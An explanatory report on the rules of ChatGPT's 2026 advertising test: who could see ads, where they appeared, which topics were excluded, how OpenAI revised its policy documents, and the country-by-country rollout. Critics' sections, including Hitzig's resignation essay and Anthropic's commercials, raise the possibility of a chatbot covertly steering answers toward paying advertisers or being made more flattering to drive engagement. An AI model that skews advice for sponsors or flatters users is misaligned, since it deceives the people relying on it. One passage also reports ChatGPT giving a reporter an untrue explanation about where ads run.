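# The rules of the ChatGPT ad test: format, placement and eligibility

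## The ad test and the documents that set its rules

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it in 2022 and ran it without advertising for more than three years. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began what it called a test, showing ads to some adult users in the United States. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026), the company wanted to broaden its sources of revenue before a possible stock market listing. The rules of the test determined who could see an ad, where it could appear and which conversations had to stay free of ads. OpenAI set them out in four documents, which it revises in different ways.

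### ChatGPT's plans

Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, within limits on messages, file uploads and images. Individuals who want more can buy one of three monthly subscriptions, and organizations have their own plans. The US prices below come from *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), which OpenAI published on 16 January, just over three weeks before the test began.

| Plan | US price, January 2026 | What the plan offered | Ads in the test |
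|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited messages, uploads and images | Yes |
| Go | $8 a month | Ten times the Free plan's messages, uploads and images; longer memory | Yes |
| Plus | $20 a month | More access to the stronger reasoning model; a coding agent; higher limits than Go | No |
| Pro | $200 a month | Full access to the most powerful model; the longest memory; early previews of features | No |
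| Business, Enterprise, Education | Separate pricing | Accounts for companies and schools | No |

Go differs from the other plans because its subscribers pay and can still see ads. OpenAI first sold it in India in August 2025, at ₹399 a month. That was a fifth of the price of Plus, which Business Standard (2025) reported cost ₹1,999 there at the time. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) converted the Indian price to about $4.40, a little over half of what Americans would pay. OpenAI brought Go to 170 more countries over the following months, and on 16 January 2026 it made the plan available in the United States and everywhere else ChatGPT operates.

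OpenAI announced the ads on the day Go became available in the US, 24 days before the test started. Early subscribers in India had already been using the plan for months. For US subscribers, the cheapest plan without ads or reduced limits was Plus, which cost $12 a month more than Go.

The plans that show ads have not changed since. When OpenAI prepared to bring ads to 31 European countries in August 2026, it wrote in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) that only Free and Go users would see them, as in its existing markets.

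### The rules in February 2026

At the start of the test the main rules were these:

- OpenAI showed ads only in the United States.
- A user had to be an adult and logged in to an account. OpenAI excluded anyone who had given an age under 18, and anyone whom its own system predicted to be under 18.
- Only the Free and Go plans carried ads.
- One ad at a time could appear below a response, apart from the answer and with a label marking it as sponsored.
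- No ad could appear near sensitive or regulated topics. OpenAI's examples were health, mental health and politics.
- A user could dismiss any ad and tell OpenAI why.

OpenAI had already described nearly all of this in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), its January announcement of the planned test. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the launch post of 9 February, confirmed most of the plan in similar words but was less exact about where ads would appear. OpenAI had written in January that ads would go at the bottom of answers, but in the launch post it promised only that they would be visually separate and showed their position in a picture of a grocery listing beneath some tips for a potluck.

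The limit of one ad at a time comes from a different source, OpenAI's help article for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*. The article sets the limit at one "ad unit", meaning a single labeled box from one advertiser with one or more images in it. This was the wording in October 2026. The page keeps no earlier versions, so it doesn't show how OpenAI phrased the limit in February, or whether the article included it then.

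### Four documents, revised in four ways

The January announcement is the only one of the four documents that OpenAI has not revised. The page has its original date, 16 January 2026, and no later notes. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, signed it. It sets out the plan for the US test and five advertising principles, which the later documents repeat. The plan and the principles differ in how long they bind the company. Some sentences are promises without an end date, such as the one to "always offer a way to not see ads in ChatGPT". Others cover an opening phase and begin with words like "to start" or "during our test".

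OpenAI stated the exclusion of minors and the ban on sensitive topics in one sentence, which it repeated in the launch post. Read strictly, that sentence applies both rules only to the test. This wording matters for judging whether OpenAI later broke a promise or simply ended a test phase.

The launch post sets the rules for the start of the test, covering who took part, how OpenAI chose ads, what advertisers learned and what users could control. OpenAI added notes on 26 March, 7 May and 11 August 2026, each above the last, and left the original February text unchanged below them. The page is now dated 11 August and opens with the news that ads have launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Further down, a sentence from February still begins "Today, we're beginning to test ads in ChatGPT in the U.S."

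A line above the old text gives its original date, so an attentive reader can sort out the geography. The other rules are harder to sort out because OpenAI has not marked which February sentences have lapsed. In April, for example, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, though it still kept them out of personal health conversations. The page, now dated August 2026, still carries the broader February sentence on sensitive and regulated topics, so a writer who cited it as OpenAI's rule as of that date would be wrong.

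OpenAI recorded that April change in its *Ad policies* (2026), the document written mainly for advertisers. Its four parts cover the conversations where ads may appear, the products advertisers may promote, the standards advertisers must meet, and how OpenAI reviews ads and acts on violations. OpenAI edits the document in place and keeps a changelog at the end. The changelog lists eight versions, from 1.0 in March 2026 to 1.7 in November.

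Version 1.0 came out in March, after the test had begun. For the first weeks, the only public rule on excluded topics was a short sentence with three examples, which appeared in the January announcement and the launch post. Today's long lists of excluded conversations and forbidden products come from the later document and were not part of the public rules in February.

The changelog is useful but lacks detail. Each entry gives a month and a sentence or two, without the old wording. Some entries record a specific change, as when OpenAI noted in August that it permitted ads for legal services in the United States. Others, such as the November entry, are vaguer. It mentions clarifications and more detail on "existing placement policies and advertiser policies", which is not enough to tell whether any particular conversation became eligible or ineligible for ads. The November text also still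 contains phrases such as "at launch" and "during the initial rollout", although the ads had been running for nine months by then.

Users get most of their practical information from the help article. It covers eligibility, ad placement, personalization settings, how to hide or report an ad, and the option to turn off ads on the Free plan in exchange for tighter limits. OpenAI revises this article in place too, but without a changelog. In October 2026 its only date stamp was "Updated: yesterday", so a saved copy doesn't show the date of the last revision.

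Parts of the text were written at different times. One answer refers to "this early test", another says that personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area, and a third describes a trial of ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. The answer about Europe is very unlikely to date from February, when the test was limited to the United States. The answer about image generation could be from any month.

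OpenAI has not stated which document prevails when two of them differ. The January announcement and the original part of the launch post are the best evidence for the rules of February 2026, because their wording dates from that time. The ad policies and the help article are better evidence for late 2026, because OpenAI keeps updating them to match current practice. All four are OpenAI's own descriptions of its conduct, so they show what the company undertook to do. Checking whether it did so requires outside observation.

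### A few advertising terms

An *impression* is one display of an ad on one user's screen, whether or not the user pays attention to it. A *click* is the user selecting the ad, and the *landing page* is the web page that then opens. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that advertisers would receive only totals such as views and clicks, and by "views" it meant impressions.

OpenAI applies its content rules to an ad's landing page as well as to the ad itself. In its ad policies, it gives the example of a food delivery ad that leads to an alcohol delivery page. The ad would be acceptable by itself, but not with that landing page.

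Advertisers usually buy in one of two ways. Under *CPM*, or cost per mille, they pay a price for every thousand impressions. Under *CPC*, or cost per click, they pay only when someone clicks. The share of impressions that lead to a click connects the two:

cost per click = CPM ÷ (1,000 × share of impressions clicked)

In a hypothetical example, an advertiser pays a CPM of $20, or $20 per thousand impressions. If one impression in a hundred leads to a click, the $20 buys ten clicks at $2 each. If only one in two hundred does, it buys five clicks at $4 each. When users ignore an ad, the advertiser bears the loss under CPM, while under CPC the loss falls on the company that shows the ad, which has used the space and earned nothing. The choice of pricing therefore affects how much OpenAI gains from showing ads that people will click.

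OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August 2026, most campaigns in ChatGPT used CPC or "outcome-optimized" bidding. In outcome-optimized bidding, the system aims for a result the advertiser values, typically a purchase or a sign-up, rather than just a click.

### From test to business

OpenAI reports its advertising income as an annualized run rate. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as an informal measure in which a company takes its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a single day and scales it up to twelve months. The figures therefore don't show how much OpenAI actually earned in a year. The company declined to tell Forlini how it makes the calculation.

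On 26 March 2026, a company spokesperson said that the US test had passed $100 million in annualized revenue, or about $8 million a month, within six weeks of its launch, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI announced annualized revenue of $1 billion from ads, which were now available in more than 40 countries. In the same post, it called advertising "one pillar" of its business model and no longer referred to a test.

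In early December, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). She warned that the higher figure is extrapolated from one peak day of sales, Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026). Dividing it by 365 gives about $8 million for that day, roughly a month's revenue at the March pace.

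More than 100,000 advertisers were using the platform by October, up from 20,000 in late August, and it was available in 83 countries, according to company figures in The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Forlini, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, puts OpenAI's total run rate at roughly $50 billion at the end of November. Even at the pre-holiday pace of $2 billion, advertising made up about 4 percent of that total.

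## How OpenAI presented the plan in January 2026

OpenAI opened its January 2026 announcement of ads by writing that AI was nearly good enough to give everyone a "personal super-assistant", and that access to it would affect whether it spreads opportunity or reinforces existing divides. The post then introduced ads as a way to pay for that access.

### Ads as a way to pay for access

OpenAI said in its announcement that ads would let more people use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". The first benefit matches Go and the second matches Free, the two plans that would carry ads. Go became available in the United States on the same day, so OpenAI could present the ads alongside a new, cheaper plan.

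OpenAI pays for the computing behind every ChatGPT answer. In December 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI insists its shopping suggestions shouldn't be seen as advertising* put the share of ChatGPT users on the free tier at roughly 95 percent. If subscriptions can't cover the cost of those users, OpenAI has to limit their use, absorb the loss or find someone else to pay. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, defended the plan on these grounds at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January. She said that OpenAI's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

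OpenAI gave no figures to support the argument. It did not say how far ads would raise the limits on free use or how much of the income would go toward raising them, so outsiders have no target to compare the results with. It also described its subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong" and did not mention its losses. Internal documents obtained by The Information projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The losses probably gave OpenAI a strong motive to sell ads whether or not access improved. The access argument could still be true, since a company that loses money on free users has a reason to cut their limits.

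Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its chatbot app Gemini, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026).

### The five principles

The announcement lists five principles for advertising. The first, *mission alignment*, is a statement of motive, in which OpenAI wrote that it pursues advertising only to support its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) benefits everyone. It is hard to think of evidence that would show OpenAI had broken this promise.

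*Answer independence* is much more specific. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would optimize answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that ads would always be separate and clearly labeled. When Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products as "CEO of Applications", shared the announcement on X, she wrote that "most importantly" ads would not influence the answers. At her previous company, the grocery delivery service Instacart, she had overseen the development of its advertising product, according to PPC Land (2026). Any user can check whether an ad has a label, but it is much harder to check whether ads influence the answers. A later section covers attempts to do so. The promise does not prevent the conversation from influencing the choice of ad, which OpenAI planned to allow from the start.

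Under *conversation privacy*, OpenAI promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. The promise did not cover OpenAI's own ad system. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company explained that it would choose ads based on the current conversation.

Under the *choice and control* principle, users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads. OpenAI also promised always to offer a way to avoid ads, "including a paid tier that's ad-free". One ad-free paid plan would be enough to keep this promise. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, pointed out that OpenAI could still put ads on other paid plans. In the announcement, OpenAI also states that Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise "will not include ads", but this statement is not one of the principles and does not include the word "always". OpenAI has since added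 a way to avoid ads on the Free plan too.

Under the last principle, *long-term value*, OpenAI wrote that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI can measure time spent, but no one else has the data. The first commitment is also narrow, because a company could ignore the length of visits and still work hard to make people come back every day. The second sets no threshold, so OpenAI could defend almost any decision as good for trust in the long run.

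### Which promises were permanent

The table sorts the main promises in the announcement by how firmly OpenAI worded them.

| Wording | What OpenAI promised or hoped for |
|---|---|
| "Always" or "never" | Separate, clearly labeled ads; no sale of user data to advertisers; some way to avoid ads |
| No end date, but no "always" | Answers free of ad influence; conversations private from advertisers; controls over personalization and ad data; no optimizing for time spent; no ads on Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise |
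| Tied to the test or its start | Ads at the bottom of answers; only logged-in US adults on Free and Go; no ads for users under 18; no ads near health, mental health or politics |
| Hopes and plans | Ads that users can question; ads more helpful than any others; help for small businesses competing with larger ones |

The promise about answers is firmer than its place in the table suggests, because two of OpenAI's sentences together amount to a permanent promise. The principle, "Ads do not influence the answers", is in the present tense, and OpenAI published it before showing any ads. But OpenAI also wrote, in the paragraph leading up to the principles, that users need to trust that responses are driven by usefulness, "never by advertising".

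The temporary rules in the third row include the protections for minors and for sensitive conversations, which parents and patients would probably care about most. OpenAI also wrote that it would "refine how ads show up over time", but that its commitment to users' trust would not change. OpenAI could therefore move an ad to a different part of the screen without breaking its principles, as long as the ad remained separate and labeled.

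### The two mock-ups

OpenAI illustrated the plan with two invented conversations. In the first, ChatGPT suggests recipes for a Mexican dinner party. A labeled, sponsored listing for hot sauce from a shop called Harvest Groceries appears below the answer.

The second shows a conversation about a trip to Santa Fe, New Mexico, with a sponsored listing for desert cottages from "Pueblo & Pine". A second phone screen shows a follow-up chat with a text box. OpenAI wrote that people might "soon" be able to ask an ad the questions they need answered before buying. It did not explain who would write the replies or whether the advertiser could give instructions for them.

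The NYU Stern Center saw this as a step toward ads inside ChatGPT's answers. It doubted that advertisers would be satisfied with a labeled box when ChatGPT's main attraction is personal conversation. The mock-up doesn't go that far, since the listing is labeled and questions about it appear in a separate view. But a user who asks about the cottage listing is talking to some kind of seller's representative in an app they otherwise use for advice.

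In Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and a data scientist cited a 2023 meta-analysis of 121 randomized trials, which found AI models as good as humans at shifting people's attitudes and behavior. The finding is relevant to the Santa Fe mock-up, where software could respond to a buyer's doubts one by one, but has little bearing on the hot sauce listing, which can't respond.

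### What Altman had said about ads

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent two years publicly explaining why he disliked ads. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "kind of" hated them "as an aesthetic choice". He liked that people who paid for ChatGPT knew advertisers had no influence on its answers. He also described a "dystopic" future in which ChatGPT answers a question by recommending a product or a vacation spot. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he thought OpenAI could pay for its computing without ads and said he had a bias against them, but he would not rule them out.

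His best-known remarks came a few weeks later at Harvard, where he called ads a "last resort" as a business model and their combination with AI "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) dates the talk to October 2024, but the listing for Harvard Business School's *A fireside chat with Sam Altman OpenAI CEO at Harvard University* gives 1 May. Altman objected that ads set users' interests against those of the company serving them. He preferred that wealthier customers pay for subscriptions so that others could use ChatGPT for free.

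Altman's opposition to advertising softened over the following year. When Stratechery asked him in March 2025 whether a service for billions of people would need advertising, he replied, "I hope not. I'm not opposed" (*An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). He was more interested in taking a commission of perhaps 2 percent when people bought products they had found through ChatGPT, without accepting money to change its recommendations. That June he said on OpenAI's podcast that altering answers for whoever paid more would be a "trust-destroying moment", according to Business Today's *ChatGPT ads could be coming soon says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

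In October 2025, Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that he had bought many things through Instagram ads, and that they had made him think "maybe ads don't always suck". Later that month, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said he expected OpenAI to try ads at some point but did not think they were its biggest revenue opportunity. He added that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, the damage to its relationship with users would probably be "catastrophic".

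Altman never stopped objecting to paid influence on answers, and the promise of answer independence addresses that objection directly. His broader argument at Harvard concerned conflicts of interest between a company and its users. If advertising creates such a conflict, clear labels don't remove it. Only the promise to put trust ahead of revenue addresses this problem, and it is one of the hardest principles to check.

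Altman's comments in October suggest that he had come to see ads as one of several sources of income and no longer disliked all of them. Tubefilter, however, took "last resort" literally and found the plan troubling for a company that, by his account, had about $1.4 trillion in spending commitments over eight years.

### The delay and the Target prompt

On Monday, 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged that it was working on ads. But it was already testing several types, including some related to online shopping, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising,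 report says* (2025).

That same week, paying subscribers complained about a ChatGPT prompt that looked very much like an ad. It read "Shop for home and groceries. Connect Target" and invited them to link their accounts to the American retailer. The prompt came from a feature that suggested other companies' apps when they seemed relevant to a conversation.

TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) describes differing responses from OpenAI's executives. On 5 December, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, agreed that anything that feels like an ad needs careful handling and wrote that "we fell short". OpenAI had turned off the app suggestions while it worked to make them more precise. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company had "no live tests for ads" and that the screenshots were "either not real or not ads".

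Turley denied that OpenAI was testing ads, while Chen accepted that the prompt could feel like one. Both could be right if "ad" means a message that a company has paid to have shown, but users could not tell from the screen whether a company had paid. In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote about a "sponsored product or service" and did not explain how it would treat unpaid suggestions for a partner's app. A strict reader could conclude that the labeling promise would not have covered the Target prompt.

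The delay turned out to be short. OpenAI announced the ad test less than seven weeks after the memo.

### Who enforces the promises

Several critics accepted that the principles sounded reasonable but asked what would make OpenAI follow them. In the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Raffaele Ciriello, a senior lecturer in business information systems, called the safeguards voluntary and easy to reinterpret. OpenAI had not explained what counted as "sensitive", how broadly it defined "health" or who would decide. Ciriello imagined someone asking how to unwind after a stressful day and seeing an ad for alcohol delivery, or asking for weekend ideas and seeing one for gambling.

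Those examples assumed that OpenAI would place no limits on what advertisers could promote, but in March it published a list of forbidden products. His question about who sets the limits remains more relevant than the examples, because OpenAI sets them itself and changed them in April.

The NYU Stern Center was more concerned about ChatGPT's answers. Users can't see how OpenAI trains its models, so they can't tell whether it has adjusted them slightly in favor of an advertiser's product. The center wanted regulators to require regular independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who work on the model's behavior, and to ban paid influence over responses. Schneier and his co-author likewise wanted companies to make commitments that outsiders can verify.

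Altman had already addressed this kind of worry in the October 2025 Stratechery interview, arguing that trust in ChatGPT would "fall precipitously" if OpenAI ever gave users less than its best answer, and that the company therefore had a strong incentive not to. This argument is reasonable for changes that people would notice. If ChatGPT began praising a sponsor's hot sauce in the middle of a recipe, users would complain, as they did about Target. But nobody would detect a slight preference for one hotel over another of similar quality, so it might never reduce their trust in OpenAI, and the case for audits rests largely on this kind of influence.

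### Anthropic's commercials

On 4 February, Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, released four commercials mocking the idea of ads in chatbot conversations. Two were for the Super Bowl, the American football final, which took place the day before OpenAI's test began. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic’s ‘Dishonest’ and ‘Authoritarian’ Super Bowl Ads* (2026) describes one in which a man asks a chatbot how to talk to his mother, and it steers the conversation toward "Golden Encounters", a fictitious site for dating older women. The slogan was that ads were coming to AI, but not to Claude.

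Altman admitted he had laughed, but called the campaign "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI would never run ads that way: "We are not stupid and we know our users would reject that", as quoted in The Verge's *Sam Altman responds to Anthropic’s ‘funny’ Super Bowl ads* (2026). He also returned to the access argument, writing that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote that the real betrayal was "control", not ads, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026).

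Altman was right about the January plan. OpenAI had promised labeled ads outside the answer, whereas the commercial shows a sales pitch inside the answer, in a conversation about a family relationship. The joke is harder to dismiss when taken as a warning about what ads might become, though Anthropic was also using it to sell Claude as the alternative. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the marketing professor Scott Galloway thought the commercial worked because it reflected how people use chatbots, often for something close to therapy.

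### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February, the day the test began. Two days later The New York Times published her essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) identifies as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. She did not call ads immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles, but she worried about later versions. Her essay, which DT Next reprinted in full, argued that OpenAI was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

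Hitzig's main precedent was Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes marketed as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed gradual pressure from an advertising business that rewarded engagement. She thought the stakes were higher with ChatGPT because its users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", telling it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda.

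She suspected that OpenAI's principles were already eroding, but her evidence for this is weaker. She cited reports that the company optimized ChatGPT for daily active users, and thought it probably did so by making the model more flattering. Optimizing for daily active users would not necessarily conflict with the promise about time spent. Ad revenue can't explain it either, because the reports were about ChatGPT before it had ads. OpenAI seems to have had reasons to pursue engagement even when it relied on subscriptions, and ads gave it another.

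Hitzig agreed with part of OpenAI's case. She acknowledged that ad revenue could keep powerful AI from being limited to people who can pay, and that Claude, which Anthropic says will never have ads, had a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. But she rejected the idea that the only alternative to manipulative ads was a product for the wealthy.

She proposed three other arrangements. In one, companies that use AI for valuable work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free access, much as American telecom carriers contribute to affordable service in rural areas. Altman had favored a similar idea at Harvard, but with wealthy individuals paying instead of businesses. In another, a cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests would control their data. Her model was MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members decide case by case whether to share their health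 data with researchers.

The remaining proposal would keep the ads but give a board of independent experts and user representatives binding authority over which conversation data OpenAI could use to target ads, and over what counted as a material change of policy. Such a board could have ruled on the change OpenAI made in April, which the January principles allowed the company to make alone.

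## Which accounts could be shown ads: country, plan, login and age

OpenAI's launch post limited the test to "logged-in adult users on the Free and Go subscription tiers" in the United States. These users saw an ad only if OpenAI also judged the conversation suitable and found a relevant ad. The rules on who can see ads were among the first to loosen.

### The first weeks in the United States

Many people who met all four conditions could not see ads on launch day. In an X post quoted in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests sponsored ads in ChatGPT for free US users*, OpenAI said it was starting with "a subset of free and Go users in the U.S." It left this detail out of the launch post, which reads as though the test covered every eligible adult from the first day. An OpenAI spokesperson said ads would reach all eligible users within several weeks, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where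 My Ads Were*.

Early reports are hard to interpret because the test started gradually. Someone who used ChatGPT for a week in February without seeing an ad might not have been in the first group, or might not have discussed any topic that advertisers wanted their ads to appear beside.

When a reporter at AdExchanger, a trade publication on digital advertising, asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing, it answered that ads ran only on mobile and that the reporter was using a web browser. OpenAI's spokesperson told the publication that the answer was entirely untrue and that ads would run on both mobile and desktop.

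The settings menu is a better guide. According to the help article, OpenAI gives Free and Go accounts a menu of ad controls wherever it already runs ads or is about to start. A user who finds the menu therefore knows that OpenAI has chosen their country, but not whether ads have started there.

In its help article, OpenAI lists "general location" among the information it uses to show ads, but it doesn't explain whether eligibility depends on a user's current location or home country. It's therefore unclear whether a Canadian visiting New York in February 2026 would have been included in the test.

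### From one country to dozens

OpenAI showed ads only in the United States for a little over nine weeks. On 26 March, it added a note to the launch post naming Canada, Australia and New Zealand as the next countries. It justified the expansion by reporting "no impact on consumer trust metrics", few dismissed ads and improving relevance. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the results had to be, or whether poor ones would have stopped the expansion. Ads went live in the three countries on 16 and 17 April, according to The Keyword, a trade site that cites OpenAI's release notes.

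On 7 May, OpenAI said it planned to expand to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea "in the coming weeks". Ads reached the UK on 6 June and Japan and South Korea on 22 June, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries* (2026). They did not reach Mexico and Brazil until 17 August, more than fourteen weeks after the announcement.

That last date conflicts with OpenAI's launch post, where a note at the top, dated 11 August, lists all five countries as launched. PPC Land's *OpenAI gains 2 Latin American markets for ChatGPT ads reaching 9 total* (2026) took the later date from OpenAI's LinkedIn post saying ads were "now live" in Mexico and Brazil. Announcing a launch six days after it happened would be odd, so probably either the August note was premature for those two countries or OpenAI edited it later and kept the old date.

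The rollout then sped up. It had reached nine countries in its first six months, but on 18 August OpenAI announced that 31 European countries would join the next week, and India followed on 29 August. The European announcement names only nine of the 31. The full group appears to be the 27 members of the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, because those are the countries in the region, apart from the UK, that OpenAI listed in early September as open to advertisers.

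| Ads began in 2026 | Countries | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | 1 |
| 16–17 April | Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 4 |
| 6 June | United Kingdom | 5 |
| 22 June | Japan, South Korea | 7 |
| 17 August | Mexico, Brazil | 9 |
| Week of 24 August | 31 European countries | 40 |
| 29 August | India | 41 |
| From 23 September | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, Vietnam | 48 |
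| From 21 October | 26 more countries | 74 |

More than half of the October group is in Latin America, where OpenAI added 14 countries, including Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Peru. The News International's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to more countries* (2026) also lists Nigeria, South Africa, Serbia, Ukraine, Cambodia, Bangladesh and Pakistan.

### Why OpenAI counts 89 countries

The running total of 74 is well below the 89 countries OpenAI reported in October in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026) also gave 89. The Information gave 83, up from 63 in September, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because adding 26 countries to 63 makes 89.

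The 89 countries seem to be those where businesses can buy ads in ChatGPT, rather than those where people see them. In September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* put the total at "more than 60 countries". Rijo found that this figure linked to a help page on Ads Manager, the website where advertisers set up and pay for campaigns without going through a salesperson. The page then listed 63 countries, exactly the number needed to reach 89 a month later.

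OpenAI doesn't always launch ads and Ads Manager in a country at the same time. A 24 June copy of its *Ads Manager Availability* still lists Japan and South Korea as "Coming Soon", although users there had been seeing ads for two days. OpenAI opened the tool to Indian businesses on 31 August, two days after ads started in India. During these gaps, advertisers could reach users in those countries through agencies or OpenAI's sales team.

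A business can also have access to Ads Manager even if ChatGPT doesn't show ads in its country. Rijo explains that eligibility depends on where the company that places and pays for the ads is legally based, not on where the audience is. A retailer registered in Egypt could in principle use the tool to advertise to people in Germany.

Egypt was one of 11 countries in the Middle East and North Africa on OpenAI's list in early September. The other 41 countries on the list had received ads by then. When OpenAI opened Ads Manager across the region on 31 August, it said ads were in "over 40" countries, which fits 41 better than the full list of 52. It wrote about buying ads in the region but did not mention users seeing them. CTech's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $1 billion* nevertheless treated the region as part of the expansion of ads, and noted that Israel was not included.

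These 11 countries, and four others that joined the list later in September, account for the difference between 74 and 89. OpenAI may have started ads in some or all of these 15 countries without a separate announcement, so people can probably see ads in between 74 and 89 countries.

### Why Go subscribers see ads

The plan is the easiest of the four conditions to check, because OpenAI knows which subscription each account has. It is also the only one that has not changed since February.

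Ads are common on free services but harder to explain on Go, whose subscribers already pay $8 a month. In its launch post, OpenAI said that keeping the free and Go plans "fast and reliable" takes a lot of infrastructure, which ads help pay for. By that explanation, Go's price is discounted and advertisers make up part of the difference.

The explanation is plausible, since Go launched with ten times as many messages as the Free plan and every answer uses computing power. But OpenAI did not disclose what a Go subscriber costs to serve, so it isn't possible to check whether the plan needs ads to cover its costs.

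There are also commercial reasons to show ads on Go that OpenAI did not mention. If Go had no ads, OpenAI could no longer show ads to free users who upgraded to it. Those users may be especially attractive to advertisers, because they use ChatGPT enough to want higher limits and have shown that they will pay for things online. Ads on Go also give subscribers a reason to upgrade to Plus.

Subscribers in India, the first country to get Go, had the plan for about a year before ads arrived.

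In January, OpenAI listed Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise as ad-free plans. It added Education in the launch post, without commenting on the change. Nothing suggests that OpenAI ever planned to show ads in Education accounts, so the January list was probably incomplete.

Later lists of ad-free plans were shorter again. In its announcements for Europe and Southeast Asia, OpenAI named only Plus, Pro and Enterprise. Its November help page for advertisers rules out ads on Plus, Pro "or any Business plan", also without mentioning Education. Rijo noticed the shrinking list and found no sign that the rule had changed. The shorter lists look like shorthand, since OpenAI's 15 August email to European users and the October version of the help article both included Education.

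A $20-a-month subscription removes ads, so people with less money are more likely to be on a plan that has them. An August 2026 study suggests that income may also affect who sees ads apart from the choice of plan. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts, a method known as a sock puppet audit, and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Among real users, the option to pay for an ad-free plan could widen that difference.

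### Ads for people who are not logged in

At launch, the login requirement made the plan and age rules enforceable. Both rules depend on account information, which OpenAI does not have for people who use ChatGPT without logging in. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that OpenAI's help pages in February listed being logged out as one of the situations in which no ads would appear.

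OpenAI planned from the start to drop the login requirement. In the week of the launch, its spokesperson told AdExchanger that the next round of testing would include logged-out users, but gave no date.

ChatGPT began showing ads to logged-out users in April. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* describes a woman outside the advertising industry who asked ChatGPT for resume advice without logging in. In 10 to 15 minutes she saw two ads, one for the design tool Canva and one for JobCopilot. A prompt to log in or sign up partly covered one of them. She found the ads clearly marked and did not trust ChatGPT any less, but thought she might not have noticed them if she hadn't read about them in the news.

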